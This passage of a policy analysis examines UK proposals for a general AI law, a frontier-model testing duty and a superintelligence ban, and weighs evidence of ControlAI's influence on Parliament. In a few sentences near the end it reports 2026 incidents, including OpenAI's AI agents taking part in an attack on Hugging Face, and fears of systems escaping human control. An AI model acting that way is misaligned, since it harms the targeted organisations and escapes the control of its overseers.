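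Ministers have not said which targeted measures they meant. According to Breese, they were still struggling a month later to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks to address. The October amendment on AI-related cyber incidents is the closest thing to a targeted measure so far, though it would not give inspectors a general right to enter an AI laboratory.

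## Proposals for a general AI law

Alex Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. On 14 September 2026, six days after he introduced his bill to ban superintelligence, the committee called for a much wider AI law. It would cover every sector and deal mainly with harms from AI already in use, such as software that rejects job applicants or flags benefit claimants for fraud. Lord Holmes of Richmond has been trying to pass a general law of this kind since 2023.

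Many parliamentarians who want binding rules on AI are thinking mostly of these harms. A general law could exist alongside a law on frontier models, and some members want both. But the government has not found time for any AI bill since 2024, so in practice the two proposals compete for the same place in its legislative programme.

Proposals for a general AI law also compete with superintelligence for speaking time in Parliament. When Baroness Berger asked about superintelligence on 3 February 2026, Lord Clement-Jones used his turn to talk about the Council of Europe's AI convention, which he said would bind the UK to make AI compatible with human rights (Hansard, 2026). A focus on future models can also displace concerns about current ones. In October 2025 a witness complained to the human rights committee that ministers had described the scope of their promised bill as "tomorrow's models,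 not today's". The witness expected it to do little about systems such as ChatGPT, according to the UK Parliament transcript. ControlAI wants a law aimed at the few companies with the most powerful models, but people worried about AI at work may see that narrow focus as a defect.

### Lord Holmes's bill

Holmes, a Conservative, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. Clause 1 would create an AI Authority to monitor how well regulation works across the economy. Holmes (2025) explained in *AI Regulation Report 2* that clause 2 sets out principles to which the Authority "must have regard" and clause 6 promotes public engagement. He wrote in *the urgent need for uk ai legislation now* that the bill would also strengthen duties on transparency, labelling, auditing and the use of copyrighted works.

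A duty to have regard to a principle is fairly weak, because the Authority would have to consider safety, for example, but could decide that something else mattered more. One body looking for gaps between regulators could still be useful, especially for people who do not know where to complain. But monitoring the regulatory system is a much weaker power than the right to test a frontier model before release.

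The first version got further than most private members' bills. It had its second reading in the Lords in March 2024 and its third on 10 May, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*. Peers skipped the committee stage, which they do when nobody has tabled an amendment, so the bill's passage shows that no peer was determined to stop it, but not that the House examined and approved its details. Parliament dissolved for the general election less than three weeks after the third reading, before MPs had debated the bill.

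Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025. This time it had only a first reading, a formality without debate, and it fell when the session ended in spring 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26* calls Lords private members' bills "extremely unlikely to become law", because they generally have to pass second reading in the Commons without debate or opposition.

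### The debate of 4 June 2026

With no bill before the House, Holmes used a question for short debate to ask ministers for their view of the case for a cross-sector law. Seventeen peers, including Holmes, spoke in the debate, which ended with Baroness Lloyd's reply after less than an hour (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Harding complained that the subject deserved more than "two-minute soundbites".

Holmes argued that AI was keeping young people off job shortlists without their knowing that a machine had rejected them. He said good regulation could help an industry grow, as it had in telecoms. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, listed the problems AI causes for lawyers, including confidentiality, bias and copyright, and said other sectors face exactly the same ones. He therefore wanted one set of principles, adjusted for each sector where necessary, and preferably one regulator.

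Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, wanted a short act requiring existing regulators to apply common principles, but no single AI regulator. His compromise would be much quicker to set up than a new authority, but it would not help anyone whose problem falls outside every regulator's remit.

Lord Young of Acton opposed a cross-sector regulator in Britain, arguing that more red tape would favour large companies with compliance departments over small competitors. He preferred transnational rules, which he wanted ministers to develop with the United States. His objection to red tape is fair against a general law, which would affect thousands of small firms, but weak against a law covering only a few of the richest AI companies. Young also said that Anthropic's decision to give its Mythos model to AISI for testing showed that companies have a commercial reason to put safety first. Three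 months later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI.

A few speakers were more concerned with frontier models. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer who has signed the campaign statement, said regulating AI at the point of use left a major gap because the serious risks from models such as Mythos arise during development. Lord Tarassenko wanted an act to make AISI an independent statutory body, so that a future government could not close it overnight. He had proposed a private member's bill to do this, but it did not win a place in the ballot.

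Lloyd replied that regulators understand their own sectors best. In January the government had written to 19 regulators asking for plans to enable safe innovation with AI. When Holmes asked what would happen in a sector without a competent regulator, she said consistency was not always the most important principle. That answer, even if true, does not help someone with no regulator to turn to.

Near the end, Harper asked why the government had abandoned its commitment to cross-sector legislation. Labour had promised a law only for frontier developers, but Lloyd did not correct him. She repeated that AI is a general-purpose technology best regulated where people use it. That is a reasonable answer to Harper's question, but not to Watson's earlier question about why ministers had dropped the narrower promise. When parliamentarians confuse the two proposals, ministers can more easily reject both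 with an argument that applies to only one.

### The human rights committee's report

The committee's inquiry took written evidence until September 2025 and finished its public hearings in February 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Ofcom and Narayan among the witnesses. A committee transcript shows that it also heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written a book on superintelligence.

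Witnesses disagreed about how much needed to change. The technology companies told the committee they would welcome more consistent standards across countries, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. The Information Commissioner's Office, speaking only about privacy and data protection, said the problems AI causes were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", as quoted in Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The committee found that regulators had no power to test AI systems before release or to stop a dangerous one from reaching the market.

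It also found that the law puts too much responsibility on organisations that use AI and too little on those that build it. Suppose an employer buys software that marks down women's job applications. A rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved. If she does, she can bring a claim against the employer, which may not understand how the software works. The Equality Act may not apply to the developer, because the developer sold the software to another business, and the contract may exclude the developer's liability. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes these gaps.

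The committee proposes an AI bill that would give everyone in the supply chain duties based on their role and the seriousness of the risk. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), the committee gives shopping and planning social events as examples of low-risk uses that would face few requirements. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. The bill would ban some uses, including subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions, and the exact list would be decided after a public consultation.

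A single independent regulator would enforce all this. It could test systems, keep them off the market or order their withdrawal, and penalise companies that broke its codes of practice. It could also order a remedy for an individual, so the rejected applicant would not have to pay for a court case.

Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, raised two practical objections. A single regulator might lack the specialist knowledge to supervise both hospitals and law firms. AI products also change constantly, so there is never a final version to approve. The regulator could address the first problem by drawing on the sector regulators' expertise. The second is harder to solve, because an update might make an approved system more dangerous, but requiring approval for every update would be unworkable. The bill would have to say which updates were big enough to need fresh approval.

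### What the report says about superintelligence

The report also recommends a ban on very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control. It gives artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence as examples and says their development and provision "would be prohibited", according to Rijo. Ten members were present when the committee agreed the text. The recommendation is more formal support for a ban than parliamentarians' signatures, because it comes from a committee of both Houses that had spent months taking evidence.

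The committee's wording could go further than Sobel's bill because it also mentions artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI, which several companies are openly trying to build. The committee might have meant to ban all such systems or only those that risk serious harm. A bill would have to specify which, since a ban on all of them would outlaw the main goal of much of the industry.

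The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, concentrates on the new regulator and AI already in use, as does ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Neither mentions the ban, which was not the committee's main message.

There is little sign that Sobel used the committee to promote his own bill. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Lord Alton of Liverpool chaired both the February hearing with Narayan and the September meeting that agreed the report. Sobel's published comments, reported in LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*, were about a single regulator and redress for individuals.

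The recommendation closest to the campaign statement is to put AISI on a statutory footing and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones for testing. The committee's proposed bill would therefore combine a general law, a frontier-model law and a ban on superintelligence.

### A missed deadline

The government should have responded by 14 November 2026, two months after publication. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* said the deadline had passed "with no commitments". On 1 December, Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) was still calling for a response.

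The letter's signatories, who work on human rights and technology policy, asked Burnham for a bill that would create an independent regulator, impose duties throughout the AI lifecycle and ban AI incompatible with human rights. They also wanted the UK to ratify the Council of Europe convention. They did not mention superintelligence or AISI. The committee had put both sets of demands in one report, but the signatories were campaigning mainly for the general law.

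The delay is weak evidence that ministers had decided to reject the report, because governments often reply late to committees and Burnham's was preparing its international proposals that month. But by early December ministers had not given their reasons for accepting or refusing any of the report's 20 recommendations.

### How the three laws would treat an unreleased model

| | General act | Frontier-model law | Ban on superintelligence |
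|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Companies and public bodies that build, supply or use AI | The few companies with the most powerful models | Anyone developing, deploying or operating superintelligence |
| When it applies | Mainly when someone supplies or uses a system, though the committee's version also covers development | When a company has a new model to test | From development onwards |
| What it does about an unreleased model | Little under Holmes's bill; the committee's would require developers to manage serious risks | Makes the company submit the model for testing | Makes further work a crime if it falls within the ban |

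Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. It has not released the model but is using it to help build the next one. Under Holmes's bill, the AI Authority might notice that no regulator was responsible for this, but nobody would gain the power to inspect the model as a result. The general duties the committee proposed would require the company to assess and reduce the danger. The company would also need prior approval, but only if using a model internally counted as deploying it.

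A frontier-model law would ensure that the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a model in time only if the company's duty to submit it began early enough. If the duty began shortly before public release, the company could use the model privately for months without independent testing. Requiring testing as soon as training ended, or before the company first used the model for its own research, would be safer. Parliament would also have to decide whether AISI could stop the company from using the model or only report its findings.

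Sobel's ban could apply to the company earliest, because ControlAI's draft lists hacking ability as a warning sign. The company would have to take precautions, and the government could order it to stop. But a dangerous model outside the draft's definitions would remain legal, while a testing duty would cover every new model above whatever threshold Parliament set.

The campaign statement calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which most naturally means a law on frontier models. A ban would also fit that wording, though the statement does not call for one. Holmes's bill would probably not be enough, because it would regulate AI in general without clearly placing duties on the developers of the most powerful models. The testing requirement in the committee's bill would satisfy the statement even if ministers removed the ban.

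The committee's bill would also be the slowest to pass. Ministers would have to consult on banned uses, set up a regulator and decide how its work fitted with that of AISI and the existing regulators. The 2025 plan to combine frontier AI with copyright showed how easily a larger bill can delay a smaller one. Ministers could pass the testing duty first, which would need few clauses and could use an existing institute. Supporters of the general law have good reason to distrust that plan. After passing one AI act, ministers could say they had kept their manifesto promise, even though rejected job applicants would still have no regulator to help them.

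## Whether the pledge campaign caused the parliamentary activity

ControlAI said in its review of 2025 that its campaign had "led to two debates in the UK parliament", meaning the Lords debates of January 2026. lgonza, whose assessment is friendly to the campaign, says in the summary that ControlAI "spearheaded" those debates but later writes only that they "have followed".

ControlAI's campaign clearly collected signatures. It also prompted some of the activity in Parliament, but there is very little evidence that it has changed what the government does.

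### The signatures

The signatures would not exist without ControlAI, which wrote the statement and asked members to sign it. It is harder to tell whether its briefings changed anyone's mind. As lgonza accepts, some signatories might have reached the same view anyway, because press coverage of AI risk was growing. Even so, lgonza concludes that ControlAI was the major contributor to parliamentarians speaking out, because no other country's legislators have acknowledged extinction risk as strongly.

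That is weak evidence, because Britain is unusual in other ways. It hosted the first AI safety summit, it has AISI and Google DeepMind, and its governing party had promised a law. ControlAI's work in Canada is a slightly better test. One staff member there met 100 legislators in about nine months, and several hearings on superintelligence followed. If parliamentary activity keeps following wherever ControlAI starts work, coincidence will become a less likely explanation.

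### ControlAI and eight other campaigns

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen for variety in method, size and political context. For each campaign, lgonza and a co-author collected the number of supporters, the time it took to recruit them, the number of staff and any advantages it had at the start. They found that ControlAI had recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, which was among the fastest rates in the group and equal to about 31 a year for each of its three parliamentary staff. It did this without insider founders, existing contacts or celebrity backers.

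Two of the eight are especially useful for judging what signatures can lead to. Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask in May 2005 to demand a binding climate law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs (64% of the Commons) signed an early day motion, a formal motion that the House almost never debates. The Queen's Speech included a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

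Zero Hour has campaigned since 2020 for a Climate and Nature Bill. The bill has won the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers but has not become law.

Zero Hour has the support of more than four times as many MPs as the 44 on ControlAI's list, but it has not secured a law. The Big Ask had the support of most MPs, and the Conservative leader, David Cameron, was also calling for a climate bill, so ministers had little to gain by refusing. ControlAI can fairly say that signing its statement is a bigger commitment for an MP than signing an early day motion. But even if each of its signatures counted as several of the Big Ask's, ControlAI would still have much less support.

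The assessment also says that ControlAI gained more supporters per member of staff than Zero Hour, but its own figures do not clearly show this. Zero Hour recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year with one or two parliamentary staff, or 22 to 45 per staff member. ControlAI's total includes 32 members of devolved legislatures, whereas all of Zero Hour's supporters sat at Westminster. Counting only Westminster, ControlAI recruited faster than Zero Hour, at about 70 a year, but this was about 23 per staff member, so it was probably no more efficient.

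Even the comparison of speed is somewhat too favourable to ControlAI. The assessment compares ControlAI's first 16 months with Zero Hour's average over five and a half years, and campaigns tend to win over the easiest people first. It also leaves out the important advantage ControlAI had in starting a few months after Labour promised the law that the statement asks for.

The assessment states that it cannot separate the effect of ControlAI's method from that of its staff's skill, and that its search for earlier groups of legislators who had acknowledged extinction risk was not exhaustive. The assessors also have close ties to ControlAI. Their group, Torchbearer Community, says it built a tool whose users have sent 140,000 messages to lawmakers "along with ControlAI".

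The assessment's most important limit is that it measures how well campaigns recruit supporters, not whether they lead to legislation. All eight comparison campaigns were well known and relatively successful, so they cannot show how often a campaign with 125 signatures ends in a law. Many campaigns have presumably collected a similar number and then ended without producing one.

### Speeches, a clause and a bill

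There is much better evidence that ControlAI influenced what members did in Parliament. On 29 January, Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked it in the chamber for its support (Hansard, 2026). Three weeks earlier, Lord Fairfax said that ControlAI had helped him prepare his speech. In the same debate, Baroness Ritchie said she understood from "helpful briefings by ControlAI policy advisers" that nobody was close to a technical way of controlling superintelligence (Hansard, 2026).

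Some of the wording also suggests a common source. On 8 January Lord Goldsmith warned against being "left scrambling for retroactive solutions", and on 29 January Foster warned against being "caught scrambling with retroactive fixes". Foster had spoken in the first debate, so she may have remembered the phrase. But she also described superintelligent systems as "upending international stability", and new clause 12, tabled in March, contained almost the same words. ControlAI says it advised on the clause, so this second phrase probably came from its staff.

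The campaign's effect is clearest in the bill to ban superintelligence, because ControlAI wrote it. Somebody else might eventually have proposed a ban, but it would have been a different bill. Alex Sobel, who tabled new clause 12, had argued for a ban himself three months earlier, in a LabourList article of December 2025 that proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. He had almost certainly signed the statement by then, so ControlAI may have influenced the article too.

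ControlAI does not date its signatures, but its list seems to be roughly in the order people signed. Goldsmith is 91st of the 120 names, and ControlAI announced him as the 90th supporter on 11 November 2025. We can therefore estimate which members signed before they led the main debates, oral questions and proposals on superintelligence and loss of control.

| Activity | Led by | Signed first? |
|---|---|---|
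| Westminster Hall debate, December 2025 | Iqbal Mohamed | Not on the list |
| Lords debate, 8 January 2026 | Lord Fairfax | Yes |
| Oral question and Lords debate, 26 and 29 January | Lord Hunt | Yes |
| Oral question, 3 February | Baroness Berger | Unclear |
| New clause 12, March, and the ban bill, September | Alex Sobel | Yes |
| Lords shutdown amendment, September | Lord Clement-Jones | Yes |
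| Commons debate, November | Ben Lake | Yes |

Five of the seven had signed first. Berger is 112th on the list, so she may have signed shortly before or after her question. Two peers who asked written questions about superintelligence are also on the list. Lord Robathan signed before he asked his, and Baroness Eaton seems to have signed at about the time she asked hers.

The share falls to five out of ten if the table includes Lord Holmes, Lord Tarassenko and Ed Davey, who pressed for other kinds of AI regulation and are not on the list. Of Sobel's 11 co-sponsors on new clause 12, at least three had signed (Lake, John McDonnell and Sir Desmond Swayne), but George Freeman and Mohamed were not on the list. Melanie Ward and Luke Myer, the Labour MPs who spoke for shutdown powers in June, were not on it either.

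Many of the backbench and opposition speakers in the January debates were on the list of signatories by May. They included nine of the 12 on 8 January and four of the ten on 29 January, though one of those four, the Bishop of Hereford, may have signed after speaking. In the second debate, four of the five speakers who supported a moratorium were on the list, but none of the five who opposed or doubted it were.

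A parliamentarian who signed the pledge before speaking was not necessarily prompted by the campaign, because someone already worried about superintelligence is more likely to do both. Fairfax, for example, had ControlAI's help writing a speech, but he told peers that he had first raised the subject in his twenties, after reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*, and had spoken on it again about two years before the debate.

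### Other causes

Fairfax built his question around the warning from Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5. The House of Lords Library then prepared a briefing on it for peers. The warning helps to explain the timing of the debate and why people outside the campaign took it seriously. Ministers can ignore a campaign group much more easily than they can ignore the head of MI5. Baroness Harding, who had not signed the pledge, cited the warning, and Lord Leong began the government's reply with it.

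But McCallum had not called for a ban. Fairfax did, and his requests to ministers were very close to ControlAI's own policy.

The campaign statement opens with warnings from scientists and AI companies, and would probably have persuaded few people without them. Other organisations were also spreading the same message. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be safe. Its signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Foster cited the call in January. Clement-Jones had joined a separate appeal for international "red lines" on AI, launched at the United Nations.

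Peers would almost certainly have discussed the subject without ControlAI, since they had debated the risks of advanced AI in July 2023, more than a year before its briefings began. But an organised campaign explains better than the expert warnings do why two peers secured debates on superintelligence within three weeks of each other, and why several speakers made such similar requests.

Some members had also worked on AI for much longer than ControlAI had. Clement-Jones had co-chaired the all-party group on AI for nine years by January 2026, and he chaired the Lords committee on AI that reported in 2018. Holmes introduced his general AI bill a year before the campaign started. Long-standing interests like these explain much of the pressure for a single AI law and for stronger regulators, neither of which is in the campaign statement.

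ControlAI may still have affected what Clement-Jones proposed. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the Lords shutdown amendments as giving ministers "last resort" powers over data centres and AI systems, including the power to close premises. These are the main features of new clause 12. Clement-Jones did not need ControlAI to interest him in AI, but his amendment seems to have come from a text ControlAI had helped to write.

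The incidents of summer 2026 are the strongest rival explanation for the parliamentary activity from July onwards. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the British and American bills to growing fears that powerful systems would escape human control. In a Turkish report, *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, Mynet said the attack on Hugging Face had done most to raise lawmakers' awareness. After an Anthropic engineer resigned in September, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the engineer's warning had caused lawmakers around the world to "wake up".

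The incidents can explain why Darren Jones, who is not on ControlAI's list, wrote his open letter. They also help explain why more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter in September asking for a ban, when the number signing the milder statement had barely grown since May. ControlAI published that letter, so most likely the campaign organised the support and the incidents made it easier to find.

The events of July cannot explain the earlier activity, including the January debates, new clause 12 and the text of the ban bill. ControlAI was already looking for an MP to introduce its bill in the spring. By 28 July, about a week after OpenAI admitted its agents' role in the attack, Sobel had announced in PoliticsHome that he would introduce it. He may have agreed before the news or because of it. Given what he had written in December, he probably needed little persuading.

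### Critics of the campaign

The most hostile criticism comes from the American right. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) accuses ControlAI of using fear to bring AI under government control. It repeats a claim by the writer Sayer Ji that ControlAI drafted the American ban bill in London. But in the passage Ji quotes as proof, TIME reports that ControlAI wrote the British bill and only "consulted on" the American one.

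Ji also objects that Jaan Tallinn, who funds ControlAI, led an early investment round in Anthropic and observes its board meetings. The connection is worth knowing about, but it doesn't explain the campaign well, because a ban on superintelligence would stop Anthropic from building the kind of system it is racing to develop.

Some people who share ControlAI's fears think campaigners would achieve more by supporting AISI and better testing than by demanding an immediate halt. The British campaign partly avoids this criticism because its statement asks for regulation, which could mean compulsory testing. But ControlAI has put much of its recent effort into the ban, which ministers have rejected outright. A bill giving AISI the right to test models might have attracted Tarassenko and others who think a moratorium would be unenforceable.

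Peers who get their information mainly from campaigners may also not learn how much experts disagree about the size of the danger or how soon it might arrive. Ritchie, for example, told peers that no technical solution was in sight after hearing this from ControlAI, though many researchers would agree with the claim. Peers did hear the other side in the debate on 29 January, when half of the speakers opposed or doubted the moratorium.

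### Influence on ministers

No similar evidence connects the campaign to government policy. DSIT did not change its position when the campaign passed 100 signatories, and ministers then left the promised bill out of the King's Speech. The campaign did not prevent that delay, though most of the causes were unrelated to it.

Burnham's government has since become more worried about AI. The most likely example of ControlAI's influence is his plan for the G20, which resembles one of the requests in the September letter. But Jones and Davey had also called for treaties, and AISI had just sent Burnham its own warning. He did not take up the ban, the letter's main purpose. Berger told Ahmed in July that it was significant that the AI minister would attend Cabinet, but she did not claim that the campaign had caused this.

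ControlAI has also had far less access to ministers than the AI industry. Using government transparency returns and the register of consultant lobbyists, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and industry on AI from October 2024 to December 2025, and about one with ControlAI. DSIT ministers held 314 of the industry meetings, nearly five a week, and had no meetings with ControlAI.

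The figures for everyone else are less reliable. The assessment reports 8.7 industry voices at DSIT for each voice from outside industry, which implies about 36 outside voices, but elsewhere it gives 28. On either figure, Google and its DeepMind subsidiary, with 37 meetings, had more access to the department than all the outside voices combined.

Independent counts support the general picture, though none covers exactly the same meetings. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* reported that ministers and senior officials had 161 meetings with the technology industry in Labour's first six months, or about 27 a month, compared with about 35 in the assessment. The anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption examined ministers' meetings on data centres up to June 2026. *Zoned by the Applicants*, by europeanpowell, who advised on that research, reports its finding that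 79.3% of the organisations ministers met were businesses. The imbalance was real, but these counts provide no check on the figure for ControlAI.

All these counts miss some contact. Political advisers do not have to declare their meetings with companies, and it took a year of freedom of information requests to confirm the meetings held by Varun Chandra, Keir Starmer's business adviser. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks* reported that he met Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta, and that at least four of the meetings covered changes to regulation. People also move between government and industry, and UA.News' *UK government held 137 business meetings on data centres* reported that 38 former ministers, senior officials and special advisers had taken jobs with companies working in AI since July 2024.

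A large number of meetings does not prove that companies got what they wanted. Ministers have to meet AI companies to discuss investment, public contracts and AISI's access to models. Peter Kyle met Anthropic in each of the first three months of 2025, and the papers released about the meetings mention energy, international summits and AISI's change of name (Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025)). They record no request to drop the frontier AI bill, though parts are redacted.

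Some records are more worrying. Kyle offered to "advocate" for Amazon with the competition regulator while it was investigating the company, and the government invited Google's head of AI to "sense check" Labour's AI plans soon after the election, City AM reported. Kyle replied that meeting companies was how he delivered value for the public. These examples show some companies had opportunities to influence policy that ControlAI did not, but they don't show what happened to the bill.

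ControlAI's 160 meetings with parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office do not prove influence either. The evidence that it influenced Parliament is that members thanked it and that it helped to write some of their texts. Nobody has produced comparable evidence that it influenced ministers.
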